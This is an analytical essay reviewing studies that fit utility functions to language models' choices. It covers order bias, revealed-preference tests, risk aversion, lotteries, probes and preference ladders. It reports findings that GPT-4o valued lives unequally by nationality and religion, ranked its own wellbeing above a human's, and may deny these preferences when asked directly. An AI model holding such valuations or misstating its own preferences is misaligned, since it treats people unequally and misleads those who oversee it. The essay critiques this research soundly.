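The formula gives x more than half of the choices exactly when μx is greater than μy, so the majority choices in a fitted model are always transitive. No set of means can reproduce a cycle, so the quality of the fit is a test of coherence.

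### Selecting pairs and checking the fit

A complete survey of the 124,750 possible pairs, with 20 answers for each, would take nearly 2.5 million answers per model. Many of those answers would add almost no information, because any plausible fit already predicts choices like the one between a kayak and an asteroid impact.

Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the utilities to the model's answers. They then look for new pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. They ask the model about a batch of these pairs, refit the utilities and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they relax the criteria and, if necessary, fill the batch with random pairs. They report that this procedure gives a more accurate fit than random selection for the same number of questions.

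An optional last step is to label some of the remaining pairs with the fitted model's own confident predictions and fit once more. These labels contain no new information about the language model.

The researchers check the fitted utilities on pairs of outcomes that they did not use in the fitting. They calculate the share of these pairs in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean. Their finding that utility functions describe larger models more accurately is based on this measure. A high score supports the ranking of outcomes but not the distances between them, because a prediction of 51% counts the same as a prediction of 99%. The score also depends on which pairs are used for the check, since pairs with similar utilities are harder to predict.

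### What averaging over both orders hides

The researchers ask about each pair in both orders because many models favour one letter or position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, always chose the first option. Swapping two outcomes changes both their letters and their positions, so it can't show whether a model favours a letter or a position. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter usually matters more.

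If a model always answers "A", it chooses x whenever x comes first and never when x comes second. Averaged over the two orders, it chooses x 50% of the time, so it counts as indifferent in the fit. A model that answered at random would also average 50%, as would one that compared the two outcomes and rated them equally good.

Averaging also understates a model's real preferences. Let c be the strength of its preference for x over y, and b its bias toward the first option, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's probability to the alternative's). The log-odds of choosing x are c + b when x comes first and c − b when it comes second. The table shows how averaging affects a weak and a strong preference.

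| Preference c | Bias b | Chooses x when first | Chooses x when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 87% |

The average stays above 50% as long as c is positive, so enough answers still give the correct ranking, but the bias distorts the distances between options. On the Thurstonian scale, it reduces the weak preference to about a fifth of its proper size and the strong one to about half. If the bias is very large, all ten answers in each order may be "A", in which case they don't show even the direction of the preference.

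*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a case in which Llama 3.1 70B judged sets of product descriptions. When the set included descriptions the model had written, its choice depended on position for 72% of the items. Among the items it decided the same way in both orders, model-written text won 83% of the time, compared with 63% over all trials.

Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can avoid this distortion by averaging log-odds instead of answers, because the average of c + b and c − b is c. Researchers who have only sampled answers can estimate the bias separately. *DIAL* (2026) does this for language models that act as judges, by adding an order term to a standard model of paired comparisons. Researchers can always separate the order term from the preferences when some pair appears in both orders, so Mazeika and colleagues already have suitable data. However,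 *DIAL* assigns each judge a single bias, and a model's bias can vary between sets of questions.

### Whether order effects express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend their design by arguing that order effects express indifference. A model with no preference still has to answer "A" or "B", and on their account it has learned to give the same letter each time. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out pairs for a wide range of models, which they describe as strong evidence for their explanation.

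The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence that order effects reflect indifference than the paper suggests. Averaging reduces the effect of any habit of favouring one letter, so we would expect a better fit even if the habit had nothing to do with indifference.

The example of the car is more informative, since the letter decided only the middle comparison. But GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" every time, because its bias towards "A" is stronger than its preference. Testing amounts that are closer together would help to settle this. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when offered $4,000 or the car, but always chose $4,000 over $3,000, it couldn't be indifferent in both comparisons with the car. The car would then be exactly as good as two sums that GPT-4o ranks differently. GPT-4o would have either a weak preference hidden by its bias or a preferential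 gap of the kind that Thornley describes.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, with each pair shown in both orders. The order decided the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, 14% of those where the higher return came with more risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios had the same estimated utility. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that when language models judge answers, order affects them most if the answers are close in quality.

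Buchanan and Foster also offered models a choice between two identical portfolios, so there was no reason to prefer either. GPT-4o put almost all of its probability on the letter for one option, as Mazeika and colleagues would predict, but Llama 3.1 8B split its probability roughly 58 to 42.

Other results are harder to explain as indifference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day. A settled way of expressing indifference should not change so much between runs. If Llama 3.2 3B always chooses the first option, it probably isn't comparing the options.

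The defence works well for outcomes that are far apart in a model's ranking, where order makes little difference. For outcomes that are close together, an average of 50% could reflect indifference, a weak preference, a preferential gap or a failure to compare the two. This ambiguity affects a substantial part of the data, because the procedure for selecting pairs favours close ones.

### Choices under a budget

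Economists have an older test that requires no assumptions about random utilities. The chooser divides a budget between goods at several sets of prices, and the researcher checks whether any utility function could explain all the purchases.

Suppose a shopper has 100 points a day to spend on meat and tomatoes. On Monday, a unit of meat costs 2 points and a unit of tomatoes costs 1. She buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. She spends all her points on both days.

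On Monday, she could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 points and had 20 left over. If she always prefers having more, she must strictly prefer Monday's bundle. But on Tuesday, she could have bought Monday's bundle for 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 points, so she must also strictly prefer Tuesday's. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

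The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind. A bundle x is revealed preferred to a bundle y if the shopper bought x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases links x to y. GARP requires that she then never buys y when x is strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function accounts for all of them.

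The theorem works by looking for a utility number U and a positive weight λ for each purchase. For every two purchases i and j, these numbers must satisfy

Uj ≤ Ui + λi × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i).

For the shopper, this requires U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 20λ(Monday) and U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 20λ(Tuesday). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20 × (λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible because both weights are positive. When suitable numbers exist, linear programming can find them, a result that *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) credits to Diewert. We can then define the utility of any possible bundle by putting it in place of bundle j and taking the smallest value of the right-hand side across all purchases i.

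Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, a score for how close purchases come to satisfying GARP. To calculate it, we count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of the budget, and find the largest e at which no contradiction remains. A score of 1 means that the purchases satisfy GARP. The shopper's score is 0.8, because each bundle she rejected would have cost 80% of her budget.

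Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They gave it a set of 25 budgets in each of four domains and repeated each set 100 times. The model had no violations in 95 runs when it divided points between two risky assets, 89 when it divided them between money today and money in a month, 81 between itself and a stranger, and 92 between meat and tomatoes. Chance is very unlikely to explain these results, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who divided their points at random violated GARP. The model's average scores were at least 0.997 in every domain, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks.

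Scores fell when the researchers switched from stating prices in units per point to points per unit. The average score for sharing with a stranger fell from 0.997 to 0.698, although the budgets were the same. Scores also fell when the researchers offered 11 fixed bundles instead of a free choice of how to divide the budget.

Chen and colleagues estimated the utility functions behind the original choices and found them almost the same in every domain. The functions gave nearly equal weight to the two goods and were close to √x + √y, where x and y are the quantities. A chooser who maximises √x + √y divides her points between the goods in proportion to how many units of each a point buys. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, she spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. GPT-3.5 could have done this by copying the ratio of the numbers in the prompt, without any preference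 about meat or strangers. When prices are given in points per unit, copying the ratio would put more points into the more expensive good, and the model's purchases did lose most of their normal response to price under that wording. A model can therefore satisfy GARP by following an arithmetic rule that depends on how the question is written.

### Estimating risk preferences from a model's probabilities

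Buchanan and Foster use the fact that a model's token scores determine its choice probabilities. Their questions describe two portfolios by expected return, m, and standard deviation, s, a measure of risk, both in percent. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice. For the seven open-weight models, they read the scores of "A" and "B" directly. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimate risk preferences from repeated answers.

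They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = m − a(m² + s²),

where a measures risk aversion. (They write β for a.) They also assume that the gap between the two token scores, after correcting for position, is κ times the difference in V. The scale κ plays the same role as decision precision. A regression of the score gap on the differences in m and in m² + s² gives slopes of κ and −κa. Dividing −κa by κ gives −a, so the estimate of risk aversion doesn't depend on how decisively a model answers.

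Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Then m² + s² is 136 for the first and 1,000 for the second. A model should prefer the riskier portfolio if a is less than (10 − 6)/(1,000 − 136), or about 0.0046. Buchanan and Foster estimate a at 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, so it should take the riskier portfolio. Their estimate for Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B is 0.0114, which means it should take the safer one. These were the lowest and highest of their twelve estimates, all of which indicated risk aversion.

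The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B to have a known level of risk aversion and then measuring it with new questions. They measured 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their reported standard errors, 0.000017 and 0.000003, imply intervals that exclude the targets. The differences between the targets and the measurements are still small in practical terms, and few methods of measuring preferences have been checked against a known answer.

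The estimates for untrained models are less reliable. For open-weight models, quadratic utility explained 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps on questions chosen to make estimation efficient, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected questions. The estimates of a were similar for both sets of questions. Presenting the same portfolios in a compact format reduced the estimate of a from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed it for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

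Buchanan and Foster also tested whether a model's relative preference for two portfolios stays the same when they add a third that is worse than both. It often changed. The average score for Gemma 4 31B corresponds to the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changing by a factor of about 15. Models nearly always ranked portfolios consistently in this experiment, so the strength of their preferences was much less stable than the order.

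### Which results are cardinal

The three methods support different conclusions about how far apart outcomes are in a model's preferences.

| Method | Main assumptions | Ordinal result | Cardinal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices (Mazeika and colleagues) | Utilities vary independently and normally; averaging removes order effects | Ranking of outcomes | Distances between fitted means |
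| Budget choices (Chen and colleagues) | The chooser always prefers more | Whether some utility function fits | None, unless researchers assume a form for the function |
| Token probabilities (Buchanan and Foster) | Utility is quadratic; κ is the same for every question | Ranking of portfolios | Risk aversion and differences in utility |

Afriat's efficiency score has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but it measures how consistent a chooser is, not how strong her preferences are. Many different sets of utility numbers satisfy his theorem for the same choices, so the distances between the numbers in a set have no meaning.

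Buchanan and Foster's V is the expected value of x − ax² for a return of x. If the quadratic form is right, it is a cardinal utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because it describes how a model trades risk against return. The distances in a Thurstonian fit instead describe how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which need not match the risks it would take to get the preferred outcome. These distances are also hard to estimate when outcomes are far apart. If a model always chooses $20 over $10 and always chooses a cure for malaria over $10, neither result limits how large the distance could be, so estimating it requires comparisons with outcomes in between.

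Mazeika and colleagues rely on these distances when they calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fit utilities for several quantities of each good, then draw a curve of the form

U(N) = k ln(N) + h,

where N is the quantity and k and h are constants for that good. Suppose the curves for two countries both have k = 1, and their values of h differ by 2.3. One life in the first country then has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If k were 0.5 for both, the same difference in h would imply a rate of about 100 to 1. Modest errors in the fitted utilities can therefore produce large errors in the exchange rate.

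An exchange rate gives the quantities at which a model is indifferent between two goods. Order effects are most common in comparisons near that point. If GPT-4o answered "A" whenever two numbers of lives seemed roughly comparable, the fit would count those answers as exact ties and could still produce a precise rate.

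## Evidence that the fitted preferences are coherent

In almost every test that Mazeika and colleagues ran, more capable models came closer to choosing like an agent with a utility function. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. They report testing 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, though an appendix lists 33 chat models, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters to a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion. All the models date from 2023 or 2024.

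The trends are measured against scores on MMLU, which, like the preference questions, requires a model to answer with a letter. A model that handles lettered options badly will score poorly on MMLU and also look incoherent, whatever its preferences. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from models getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Decisive answers and cycles

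The researchers test completeness indirectly by measuring decisiveness, the average confidence with which a model picks one outcome over another. More capable models were more decisive, and more consistent when the same comparison appeared in different forms. As the researchers acknowledge, decisive answers could still be random. A model that in effect tossed a coin once for each pair of outcomes and always repeated the result would be perfectly decisive without having any ranking.

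They therefore also look for cycles, by sampling sets of three outcomes and calculating how often a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model's strict preferences were random, the three pairs would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so 25% of the sets would contain a cycle. The actual rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest.

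A low rate of preference cycles is hard to achieve if choices are noisy. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, but picks the outcome it ranks higher in any pair only 90% of the time. If we sample one answer for each pair, the chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the model has to pick the higher-ranked outcome about 99% of the time.

On the other hand, most sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. For example, a model might sort the 500 outcomes into five equal classes, from terrible to excellent, always preferring the outcome in the better class and choosing at random when both are in the same class. It can produce a cycle only when all three outcomes fall in one class, which happens about 1 time in 25, and its random choices then form a cycle a quarter of the time. Its rate of cycles is therefore about 1%, even though its answers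 to most close comparisons are random.

Held-out accuracy, the share of pairs left out of the fit in which the fitted utilities predict a model's usual choice, also rose steadily with capability. This is a broader test, since a single ranking has to cover kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid impacts. The model with five classes would do well here too, with an accuracy of about 90%, because two random outcomes fall in different classes 80% of the time, and the fit would predict all of those choices and half of the rest. High scores on these tests are good evidence that a model has a broad ranking from terrible to excellent, but weaker evidence about how it ranks outcomes that lie close together.

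### Lotteries

A ranking of sure outcomes does not show whether the distances between fitted utilities mean anything. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, then compared it with the expected utility of its prizes.

Suppose the fit gives $100 a utility of 1.2 and $0 a utility of −0.8. A lottery with an equal chance of each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.2. If the model's choices about the lottery itself imply a utility of 0.5, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in more capable models.

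These two numbers could differ, because the fitting procedure measures how reliably a model chooses, not what risks it would accept. If they match, that is some reason to treat the fitted utilities as cardinal.

Requiring a small average error is still a lenient test. In the example, the prizes are 2 units apart, so a model that places the lottery anywhere between them can't be off by more than 1. Models could reduce their errors a good deal just by recognising that a gamble is better than its worst prize and worse than its best. The test would also miss violations like the Allais paradox, where the options differ so little in expected utility that a reversal hardly affects the average error. A more informative test would vary the chance of $100 from 10% to 90% and check whether the lottery's utility rises in proportion.

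The researchers also tested implicit lotteries, in which the model has to supply the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each candidate's chances. More capable models again had smaller errors. The correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in error between models. The researchers conclude that models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula.

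This result adds little evidence unless the possible outcomes differ widely in utility. If a model considers every likely Democratic winner about equally good, any set of probabilities gives nearly the same average utility, so the model can pass the test without estimating anyone's chances.

### Money now and money later

An experiment on delayed payments shows how orderly answers can fail a stricter test. The researchers offered models either $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. They excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

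GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a dollar n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of a dollar today, for some constant k. Exponential discounting, in which a dollar loses the same percentage of its value with each month of delay, fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. Human choices often follow hyperbolic discounting too.

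Hyperbolic discounters can reverse their preferences as time passes. If k is 0.1 per month, a payment of $1,150 in two months is worth 1,150/1.2 = $958 today, so the chooser takes $1,000 now instead. If we move both payments two years further away, the $1,000 is worth 1,000/3.4 = $294 and the $1,150 is worth 1,150/3.6 = $319, so the chooser plans to wait for the larger payment, but will want to change that plan two years later. Exponential discounters never do this, because the only thing about the dates that affects their choice is the gap between them. GPT-4o's answers are orderly enough to fit a smooth curve, but a chooser who discounted according to that curve would change its plans as the payments got closer.

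### Valuing steps towards a goal

An agent with goals should value some situations for what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues used 20 small Markov processes to test whether language models do this. In a Markov process, the current state determines the probabilities of the next. Each process has two starting states and two final states. In one, the first starting state leads to the good final state 70% of the time, and the second 20% of the time.

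If the good and bad results have values g and b, the starting states, which lead to the good result with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, should have values of 0.7g + 0.3b and 0.2g + 0.8b. The researchers choose g and b to bring all four values as close as possible to the model's fitted utilities, and call the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. A good fit isn't guaranteed, because there are four utilities to match and only two adjustable numbers.

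The loss fell substantially as models became more capable. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with unrealistic probabilities, in which working hard for a promotion made it less likely. The loss was much higher, which shows that the fit depends on the probabilities. The researchers take these results as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to approve of hard work and promotions separately, because people generally write approvingly of both. Its utilities would then fit the realistic probabilities and clash with the unrealistic ones, even if it never connected the work with the promotion. Researchers could test this by telling a model that a certain firm promotes people purely by seniority. If the model values hard work as a means to promotion, its utility for working hard there should fall.

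### Choices in open text

The researchers also asked questions with no lettered options, such as the one about saving a painting from a fire, and computed each model's utility for each possible answer. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 36.6% of the time.

If a question has ten plausible answers, a random choice would match only 10% of the time, so 60% is well above chance. This also helps show that the rankings aren't a product of the A/B format. The mismatches aren't necessarily inconsistencies, because the score gives no credit for naming an option that is almost tied for first. But some of the matches may not reflect preferences. For example, if a model always names the most famous painting, its answers will match across formats because of fame.

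### Probes for utilities inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict utilities from hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces for later layers to use. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The probes were more accurate in deeper layers and larger models, and the researchers conclude that utility representations exist within the network.

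Hidden states in large models contain thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any set of utilities for 500 outcomes. If the outcomes in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs, with different partners, the probe may have memorised their utilities. Memorising is easier with larger models because their hidden states are longer. The most convincing test would use outcomes that were not in the training pairs, and compare the result with that of a probe trained on shuffled utilities.

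Even a probe that passes this test may be reading information that the model doesn't use to choose. A statistician could predict patients' incomes from the postcodes in a hospital's records, even though no doctor consults the postcode when deciding on a treatment. Similarly, a network can predict text better if it represents whether a passage describes something pleasant or terrible, because this affects which words come next. A probe could predict utilities from that information even if the network didn't use it to choose between outcomes.

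Testing whether the direction that the probe associates with higher utility affects the model's choices would require an intervention. Researchers could shift an outcome's hidden state in that direction and check whether the model then chooses that outcome more often. They would also need to check that shifts of the same size in other directions have less effect, and that the model still understands the outcome's description.

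Mazeika and colleagues intervened on preferences by retraining a model rather than editing its hidden states. They had Llama 3.3 70B simulate a citizens' assembly in which six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data voted on each question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the votes on about 10,200 comparisons between outcomes. On comparisons outside the training set, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open-text answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

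This shows that training can change a model's rankings and that the change extends to new comparisons. It doesn't identify which part of the network produces the choices, because training can alter parameters throughout the network. The drop from 36.6% to 30.0% is also consistent with training having changed answers to lettered questions more than answers in open text.

### How many lives for one life

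The exchange rates come from the fitted curves U(N) = k ln(N) + h, where N is the quantity of a good. Suppose the curve for goods of type X has k = 0.5 and h = 1, and the curve for type Y has k = 0.4 and h = 0.2. One unit of X has a utility of 1, because ln(1) is zero. For Y to have the same utility, 0.4 ln(N) + 0.2 must equal 1. This gives ln(N) = 2, so one unit of X is as good as about 7.4 units of Y.

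The rate changes with the quantity unless both curves have the same k. A hundred units of X have a utility of 0.5 × ln(100) + 1 = 3.30, and matching that takes about 2,340 units of Y, so the rate is now more than 23 to 1. The logarithm also implies that increasing the number of lives saved from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same utility as increasing it from 1 to 10. A single exchange rate between lives in two countries leaves out both features.

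The researchers exclude goods whose utilities fit the curve badly. They average rates across models using the geometric mean, so that rates of 10 and 1/10 average to 1.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both above those in the United States. In a separate experiment with years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

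Olli Järviniemi objected that these rates invite interpretations that the experiment did not test. GPT-4o's fitted rates implied that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. Järviniemi thought this was very little evidence that the model would recommend that sacrifice when advising on a military conflict, count each Japanese life ten times when comparing charities, or tolerate ten times as many deaths among American employees as among Japanese employees if it ran a company. Researchers could test these predictions by placing the model in simulated situations and changing only the nationalities. Another critic pointed out that a person who found the question misguided would still have to pick an option, and that their answer might have nothing to do with what they would do in a real situation.

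One of the researchers replied that a model's values over hypothetical situations are still worth studying. If a person said he hated people from some country, most of us would be worried even if he had never harmed one. That is a fair reason to collect the answers, but not to describe them as trades. That person states his attitude openly, whereas researchers have to fit two sets of curves to GPT-4o's answers to get its exchange rates.

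The wording of the question creates another difficulty, because it presents the options as observations rather than as the two possible results of one decision. Suppose we hear that doctors have saved ten people from a terminal illness in a country with few hospitals. This suggests that good treatment is reaching a place that needs it, and we would learn less from the same news about a rich country. Someone who values every life equally could therefore reasonably prefer the first piece of news.

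Later measurements suggest that unequal rates aren't unique to GPT-4o. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found that only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Because the method is similar, these results have the same problems of interpretation.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks countries by asking which of two the model trusts more to be a force for good, and whose growing influence it would welcome more. The model gives a brief reason before it chooses. The scores use the Elo scale, also used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. These odds aren't exchange rates, because the questions contain no quantities. A model with only a slight preference for one country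 could still choose it every time, and the rankings don't show whether the newer models would answer questions about lives as GPT-4o did.

### Why different models agree

Mazeika and colleagues also compared utilities across models. They listed each model's utilities and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two are unrelated. The arbitrary unit of each model's utilities therefore doesn't affect the result. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had developed them. When the researchers grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, utilities varied less within the more capable groups.

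Fitted utilities can differ widely. When Llama 3.3 70B simulated American politicians, the utilities it produced for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The researchers also measured models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals and compared them with those of more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. Most models clustered closely together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports that language models lean left.

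They suggest that the models converge because their pretraining data overlap. This is plausible, since developers all draw on much of the same public text, and a larger network can learn the opinions in that text more accurately. But all the models in the comparison had gone through post-training, often with similar aims, so their agreement could come from either stage. Measuring utilities in models before and after post-training would help to separate the two. If Grok 4 Fast learned from much the same public text as its competitors, its more equal valuations suggest that post-training can make a considerable difference.

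Part of the convergence may also come from measurement error. Suppose all models share the same underlying ranking, but their fitted utilities contain independent errors. If each fit has a correlation of 0.6 with the shared ranking, two fits will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. If each fit's correlation with the shared ranking rises to 0.95, the correlation between two fits rises to about 0.90. The models would seem to converge because their answers had become less noisy, even though their preferences had not changed.

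If the preferences come from shared training data, they are emergent in the sense that no developer specified them. They are also less distinctive, because models that agree that poverty is bad and asteroid impacts are worse may just have learned what most writers think.

### Is fitting a utility function too easy?

A utility function can represent an agent without describing how the agent actually decides. *The Asymmetry Argument* describes the strong claim that every moral theory, including those based on duties or virtues, can be represented by some utility function. We can represent a duty not to lie, for example, by giving a very low utility to any outcome in which the agent has lied. *Duty And Doubt*, which reviews attempts to extend decision theory to duty-based ethics, remarks that even Isaacs does not endorse the version he published in 2014. Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally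 that representation theorems, which prove that some utility function fits an agent's preferences, can't serve as the foundation of decision theory.

Researchers can always find a utility function for a language model's choices if they may redescribe the outcomes to suit its answers, as in Shah's construction, and finding one would then mean little. This objection does not apply once they have fixed the list of outcomes. There are about 10^1,134 ways to rank 500 outcomes, but about 10^37,553 possible patterns of strict preference between pairs of them, so almost every pattern contains cycles. A model that answered at random would therefore fail the tests for cycles and held-out accuracy.

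Those two tests don't exclude an arbitrary ranking, such as one in alphabetical order. Lotteries and Markov processes are more useful for this. An alphabetical program would rank a lottery by the spelling of its description, regardless of the value of its prizes. The table compares how three simple systems would probably do.

| System | Cycles | Held-out choices | Lotteries | Steps towards a goal |
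|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin once for each pair | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ranks outcomes alphabetically | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Predicts which outcome people would call better | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Decisiveness doesn't answer the objection, because the coin-tossing system is perfectly decisive. Exchange rates don't answer it either, because calculating them assumes that the utilities are meaningful. Choices in open text don't answer it because the alphabetical program could always name the painting that comes first alphabetically, which would match its own ranking.

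The system in the last row is the hardest to rule out. People prefer better odds of a good result, and they approve of the steps that usually lead to one. A model that had learned to predict these judgements accurately could therefore pass all four tests, whether or not the judgements affected its other decisions.

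## Whether more computation makes preferences more coherent

Developers can give a language model more computation for a choice by building a larger network, which does more calculation per token, or by letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences were more coherent in larger and better-trained networks, but their models answered with a single letter, so the finding does not cover longer reasoning. Later studies have varied both the network and the amount of reasoning, and their results are less consistent.

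### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test whether language models that prefer A to B also prefer an improved version of A to B. They argue that a chooser should do so, except in unusual cases. For example, a buyer who prefers a used car to a holiday should still prefer the car if the seller adds a new engine at no charge. Someone who prefers A to B, the improved A to A, and B to the improved A has circular preferences.

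The researchers started from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and removed those that couldn't improve by degrees, such as a legal change that either happens or doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, producing seven-step ladders with the original in the middle. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision.

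GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, audited the resulting 146 ladders. For a ladder to pass, the model had to choose the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, rank all seven steps correctly when it saw them in random order, and judge that each step changed only the intended property. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed.

They then had models compare every step with the same 30 statements about other matters, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven percentages, which show how often the model chose each step. Each model has 3,000 curves, based on about 420,000 answers. A curve passes the test, which the researchers call strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one step to the next. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%, because the model would have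 chosen the fifth step less often than the fourth.

Across 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning either on or off, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, a base model, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

The models could therefore usually tell which of two steps was better, but their other choices often didn't reflect that judgment. One possible reason is that two steps of a ladder differ in a single property, so the better one is obvious when they appear side by side. When a step appears next to an unrelated statement, that property is only one of many details.

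### What a failed curve shows

A curve fails if it dips even once, and it can dip in six places. If dips occurred independently with a probability of about 8% at each place, 59.5% of curves would pass. Models could therefore average 59.5% and still respond correctly to most improvements.

Some dips could also come from chance. Suppose a model's true probabilities of choosing the seven steps were those of the passing curve above. If we sampled 20 independent answers for each step, the measured curve would contain a dip more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should remove most of this randomness when a model answers directly. But when a model gives nearly identical answers each time, 20 answers provide little more information than two, one for each order. A dip then probably means that the wording of a step changed the model's answer in at least one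 order. The researchers define two checks for sampling noise, one of which resamples the answers, but their tables don't include the results.

Even a real dip can be consistent with a utility function, because in the Thurstonian model an outcome with a higher mean utility can also have a higher variance. Suppose the mean utilities are 1.0 for the fourth step, 1.2 for the fifth and 0 for the comparison statement. The variance is 1.5 for the fifth step and 0.5 for the other two. The language model then chooses the fourth step over the statement with a probability of Φ(1.0/√1.0), or 84%, and the fifth with a probability of Φ(1.2/√2.0), or 80%. The curve dips, although the language model's majority choices are transitive. Strict monotonicity is therefore a more demanding test than Mazeika and colleagues' search for cycles.

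In another respect the test is lenient, because flat curves pass. If a ladder describes better and better kitchen appliances and the comparison statement describes a cure for malaria, a coherent model will choose the cure all seven times. A model that ignored the differences between steps would produce the same curve. To separate flat curves from rising ones, the researchers tested whether each curve had a statistically significant upward trend. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, the lowest figure of any configuration, so at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant rise. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the ladders more often but scored much lower. 86.1% of its curves rose significantly and only 25.3% passed, so at least 61% rose overall but still contained a dip.

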